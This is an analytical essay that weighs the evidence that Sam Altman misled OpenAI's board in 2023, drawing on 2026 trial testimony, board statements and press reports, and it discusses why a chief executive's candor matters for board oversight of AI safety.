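According to DW, Molo cited testimony that seven former OpenAI officials thought Altman was not trustworthy. The number of officials is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence if they got their information from each other.

Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots and stories, and he passed them to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced its own concerns. When the four board members later say that Altman set executives against each other, they are largely reporting what Murati saw, with some additions from Sutskever, so their accounts should not be counted as four separate observations.

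The directors had their own experiences as well, and it helps to separate the allegations by who could know about them firsthand.

| Allegation | Firsthand source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altman didn't tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch | Toner, McCauley, Zilis | He may not have had a duty to |
| He overstated which GPT-4 features a safety panel had approved | Toner, by Hagey's account | Could be an honest mistake |
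| He wrongly told Murati that the legal department had exempted a model from review | Murati | He said it to an executive, not to the board |
| He told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | Sutskever | Sutskever was a party to the dispute |
| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar behavior | None: Sutskever had it from Murati, who had it from Lightcap | Hearsay, and Graham's account differs |

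The allegations with the best firsthand support from directors are mostly about things Altman failed to tell them. The accusations of outright lying depend more on the two executives, and on conversations whose exact wording matters. The main exception is the claim about the safety panel, which, by Hagey's account, Toner checked herself.

The accounts are still somewhat independent of one another. Murati, Sutskever and the Amodeis each described their own separate conversations, and the directors knew firsthand what had happened at board meetings. Shared grievances could have colored all these accounts, and several of the accusers now work for Altman's competitors. But they did not all leave at the same time or for the same reasons. They were not natural allies either. According to Sutskever's memo, Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and Dario Amodei against Brockman and Sutskever.

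D'Angelo could clear up a lot of this. He voted to fire Altman, probably asked for the screenshots, and then stayed on the board, where he could compare Altman's behavior before and after the firing. He is one of the few people who would know what Altman told other directors about McCauley and Toner. Heath does not mention him among the key players whose depositions became public in January 2026, and the little that the trial revealed about his role came from other people.

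In texts shown at the trial, Altman told Murati on the Sunday of the crisis that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently a new set of directors. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work. D'Angelo's search for a compromise within two days of the firing may mean that he doubted the case against Altman, or only that he saw the company was at risk of collapse. His request for screenshots suggests that he wanted proof before acting, and his vote suggests that he found it good enough. His later endorsement of Altman suggests the opposite. As a sitting director he has good reasons to keep quiet, so his silence should not count as evidence for either side.

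### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI in Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, deciding that he had filed his claims too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Most lawsuits must be filed within a set period, which generally starts when the person suing knows, or should know, that they have a grievance. A claim filed after that period fails even if the grievance is justified, so a jury that finds a claim was filed too late does not need to decide whether the defendant did anything wrong or whether he is honest.

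Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) that the judge said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The verdict does not show whether they believed Altman. They may have, or they may have thought both men were unreliable and that Musk had known about his complaint for years.

A verdict for Musk also would not have settled whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023. Musk was suing over what OpenAI had done with a charity he helped to fund, and the jury could have agreed with him about that without deciding the question of Altman's candor.

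## How much should an outsider have believed, and when?

Many people who read the statement of 17 November 2023 treated three separate claims as one:

- Altman misled the board. More than once, he left the directors with a false or badly incomplete picture of something important, whether or not he meant to.
- His conduct justified removing him.
- OpenAI had a dangerous AI system that it had not released.

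The directors wrote in OpenAI's post that Altman was "not consistently candid", a milder way of saying that he had misled them. They also wrote that "new leadership is necessary as we move forward", which implied that his removal was justified. They did not mention a dangerous system.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Proof that Altman hid a venture fund from the directors would not show that they should have fired him for it, and certainly not that OpenAI had built anything dangerous. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the removal was justified, because that depends on how much a board should tolerate from a chief executive who is otherwise very good at the job.

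### Five dates

The percentages in the table are rough judgments of how strongly a careful outsider should have believed each claim, given the public evidence. Someone could reasonably move most of them by 15 points, but the directions are easier to defend.

| Date | Altman misled the board | His conduct justified removing him | OpenAI had a dangerous unreleased system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Four directors say so publicly, without examples. Up sharply, to 65% | The directors say they have lost confidence in him. Up, to 50% | The statement doesn't mention one. No change, at about 1% |
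| 22 November 2023 | Sutskever regrets the firing but retracts nothing; reporters describe Altman's attempt to oust Toner. Down slightly, to 60% | Nearly all the staff want him back, and the board has shown them no written evidence. Down sharply, to 30% | Anonymous sources describe a warning letter about Q*. Up slightly, to 5% |
| 8 March 2024 | WilmerHale confirms the board's reasons, but D'Angelo endorses Altman. No change, at 60% | WilmerHale finds that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Down slightly, to 25% | People close to the board have denied receiving a letter. Down, to 2% |
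| End of May 2024 | Toner gives examples under her own name, and Altman disputes her account. Up, to 75% | Toner reports complaints from two executives; Taylor and Summers vouch for Altman. Up slightly, to 35% | Toner denies that a technical advance scared the board. Down, to 1% |
| End of May 2026 | Two former directors and two former executives testify that he lied or misled people. Up, to 90% | Witnesses describe false assurances about safety reviews, but Murati had wanted him to stay. Up, to 50% | Three weeks of trial produce no sign of one. Down, to well under 1% |

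The jump to 65% on the first day is large for an accusation made without evidence, which outsiders could judge only by who was making it. The four directors had heard Altman's reports themselves, and they took a legal and personal risk by accusing him in public. But directors can misjudge a chief executive, and nobody else could check what they had heard, so 90% would have been too high.

Over the next five days, an outsider's belief that the removal was justified should have fallen much further than their belief that Altman had misled the board. Suppose that on Friday they thought he had a 65% chance of having misled it, and that removal had a 70% chance of being justified if he had and a 10% chance if he hadn't. The overall chance that it was justified would be 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 49%.

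By Wednesday the directors had not publicly named a serious incident, even when doing so might have saved their positions. This made it more likely that the lapses were real but fairly minor. If the three figures drop to 60%, 50% and 5%, the chance that removal was justified falls to 32%.

The employee letter should have had a similar effect, because it was better evidence of how much OpenAI needed Altman than of how candid he had been. Some later testimony makes the signatures even less informative about his candor. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In the interview reviewed in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, Toner said staff had heard of only two options: Altman came back immediately with a new board of his choosing, or the company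 would be destroyed.

In November 2023, many people became far more confident that OpenAI had a dangerous system than the evidence justified. One anonymously sourced story should have raised an outsider's probability by a few percentage points, and the denials that followed should have reversed most of that increase.

However, if Altman kept the directors badly informed, their denials show only that they didn't know of a dangerous system. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner disputed the theory and complained that the board had not heard about key decisions in advance, so she might not have heard about a dangerous discovery either.

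Sutskever is a better witness, because as chief scientist he would almost certainly have known about a system that threatened humanity. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He is unlikely to have thought so if he had just seen such a system.

WilmerHale's findings mostly concerned the removal and the board's motives, so they should not have much changed how strongly an outsider believed that Altman had misled the board. Nor should Taylor and Summers's claim, quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman.

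Sutskever changed the available evidence more than anyone else between 2024 and 2026. His early public remarks were confusing. In December 2023 he posted that "the beatings will continue until morale improves" applied more often than it should, then deleted the post within hours. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. An outsider could reasonably have counted that in Altman's favor. But WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that at the trial he defended his part in the firing and confirmed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

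The verdict later that month should not have changed any of the three estimates, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### The directors as witnesses

The directors were best placed to say what Altman had told them, but much less able to say what happened inside the company. Of the four, only Sutskever worked there. He testified that McCauley came to OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and that he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He had not spoken to either of them often in 2023.

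For events inside OpenAI, the outside directors relied heavily on Murati, often through Sutskever. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," Sutskever testified. He repeated her claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman and didn't ask Brockman about it. An outsider should trust Toner when she says that nobody told her about ChatGPT, but be more careful when she describes how Altman treated his executives.

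The outside directors had little to gain financially from firing Altman. They held no equity in OpenAI, as they pointed out in the statement. D'Angelo's company had a competing chatbot, but it is not clear how the firing would have helped it much.

The directors may have cared more about their seats. Brockman, who chaired the board until the firing, testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least keeping him out of some decisions, after Quora launched its chatbot in February 2023. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that he had also supported removing Toner but did not specify a reason. Altman was also trying to push Toner out, so she and D'Angelo, two of the four directors, had some reason to act before they lost their votes.

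The four directors who fired Altman may have wanted to protect their own seats. That motive is hard to separate from the evidence, because Altman's alleged lie to get rid of Toner is also one of the main complaints against him. But if the four had cared mostly about keeping their seats, three of them would probably not have agreed to leave within five days.

Outsiders have a different reason to be cautious about Toner and McCauley's later accounts. The two had lost an embarrassing public fight, which gave them a motive to remember their case as stronger than it was. But their explanation has barely changed since the week of the firing.

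Four votes are also weaker evidence than four independent judgments. Suppose each director is right about a chief executive 70% of the time, and an outsider starts out undecided. If four directors reach the same view independently, they have a 97% chance of being right. If their votes reflect only two independent judgments, the chance falls to 84%, and if all four are following one person, it is 70%.

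The four directors' agreement was probably worth closer to two independent judgments than four. They discussed Altman together for weeks, read the same memos and heard from the same two executives. Sutskever had also waited for the board to lose members who were friendly to Altman, so the majority against him depended partly on timing. But discussion can correct mistakes as well as spread them, and each director had some firsthand experience of Altman.

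Zilis, who left the board eight months before the vote, provides a small check from outside the group. Asked whether she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said "there had been a couple of instances", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her ties to Musk make her account weaker evidence than the same account from almost anyone else.

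### What candor has to do with AI safety

A charge about candor can matter for AI safety even if the company has no dangerous system. Directors rely on managers to tell them which tests the staff ran on AI models and what the results were, and then decide whether to step in.

Suppose two of a company's ten planned releases skip a required safety review. If the chief executive reports this, the directors can hold those two back. If he says all ten passed, directors who believe him will do nothing, and those who no longer believe him are not much better off, because they don't know which two to stop.

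Outsiders, like the directors, depend on what the company tells them. Nolan noted in October 2026 that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to partly remedy this, since most of its directors had no shares to protect and could raise the alarm. But directors who can't trust what they hear can't give a reliable warning, and their silence is no reason for outsiders to feel reassured.

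McCauley testified that the board's main way of overseeing the company "was being called into question", TechCrunch reported. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", according to Field. That is only her paraphrase, but it suggests they distrusted him partly because of what he might one day control.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, made a similar argument about the unapproved deployment of GPT-4 in India. She testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted people to follow safety procedures reliably by the time the technology became more powerful. Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, likewise said that a board could not accept a chief executive's false claim that a model needed no review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

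A well-informed board can do a lot. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice and had on many other occasions asked for more information before a final review, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of the company. If managers had told the committee that everything was already in order, it could hardly have known when to make these requests.

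Directors can also hear from employees directly, if employees feel free to talk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company admonished him for sharing a memo about poor cybersecurity with the board, as Zvi relates in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later fired him, citing a leak, so his account is one side of a dispute. But if he is right, the directors depended on the chief executive's word more than they needed to.

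This means that if there had been a dangerous system at OpenAI in 2023, the outside directors might have been among the last to hear about it, but it doesn't make it more likely that such a system existed.

### Was it just a management conflict?

Altman attributes the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His explanation deserves serious consideration because an ordinary management conflict could have produced much of the same evidence. OpenAI was growing very fast under a chief executive who disliked confrontation. His executives competed for influence and took their frustrations to an inexperienced, part-time board, which could have mistaken chaos for deceit.

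In a 2022 document about Altman's management, Murati complained that he often gave her conflicting messages, saying that some team was failing but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She suggested that he "get informed". That sounds more like a boss who was muddled, and fairly open about it, than one who was deceiving her. In his memo, Sutskever blamed Altman's behavior for a loss of productivity as well as trust, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

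Distrust at OpenAI dated back to at least 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgments during negotiations over the company's structure, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Both men kept working with him for six more years. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer showed their message to Altman at the trial. Hartree reviewed Toner's claims in 2024 and estimated a 40% chance that personality differences explained most of the breakdown.

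One way to test this explanation is to set aside everything a management conflict would produce anyway. That removes the complaints about chaos, changing priorities and favoritism, which make up much of Sutskever's memo, and leaves what Altman told the directors or kept from them.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman said that three enhancements to GPT-4 had safety approval when only one did. He allegedly misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner to another director, and he apparently never mentioned that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The outside directors did not work for Altman or compete with him for promotion, so friction among his executives doesn't explain why those directors were so poorly informed.

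Each of these could have been an honest mistake, so the management explanation is still a decent reply to the charge that Altman lied deliberately. It is a much weaker reply to the board's statement, because the directors did not accuse him there of meaning to deceive them.

If Altman was merely disorganized, the case for removing him is weaker, because boards often deal with a disorganized chief executive by hiring a stronger deputy or setting written rules about what he must report. Toner said the directors had considered better processes before they decided to fire him, but nobody has shown that they clearly warned Altman his job was at risk.

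It is also unclear how much better a successor would have been. Sutskever testified in 2025 that, with very few exceptions, whoever ends up in charge of AGI will be good at wielding power, and that choosing that person will be a lot like choosing between politicians. If he is right, the board might have replaced Altman with someone it had nearly as much reason to distrust.
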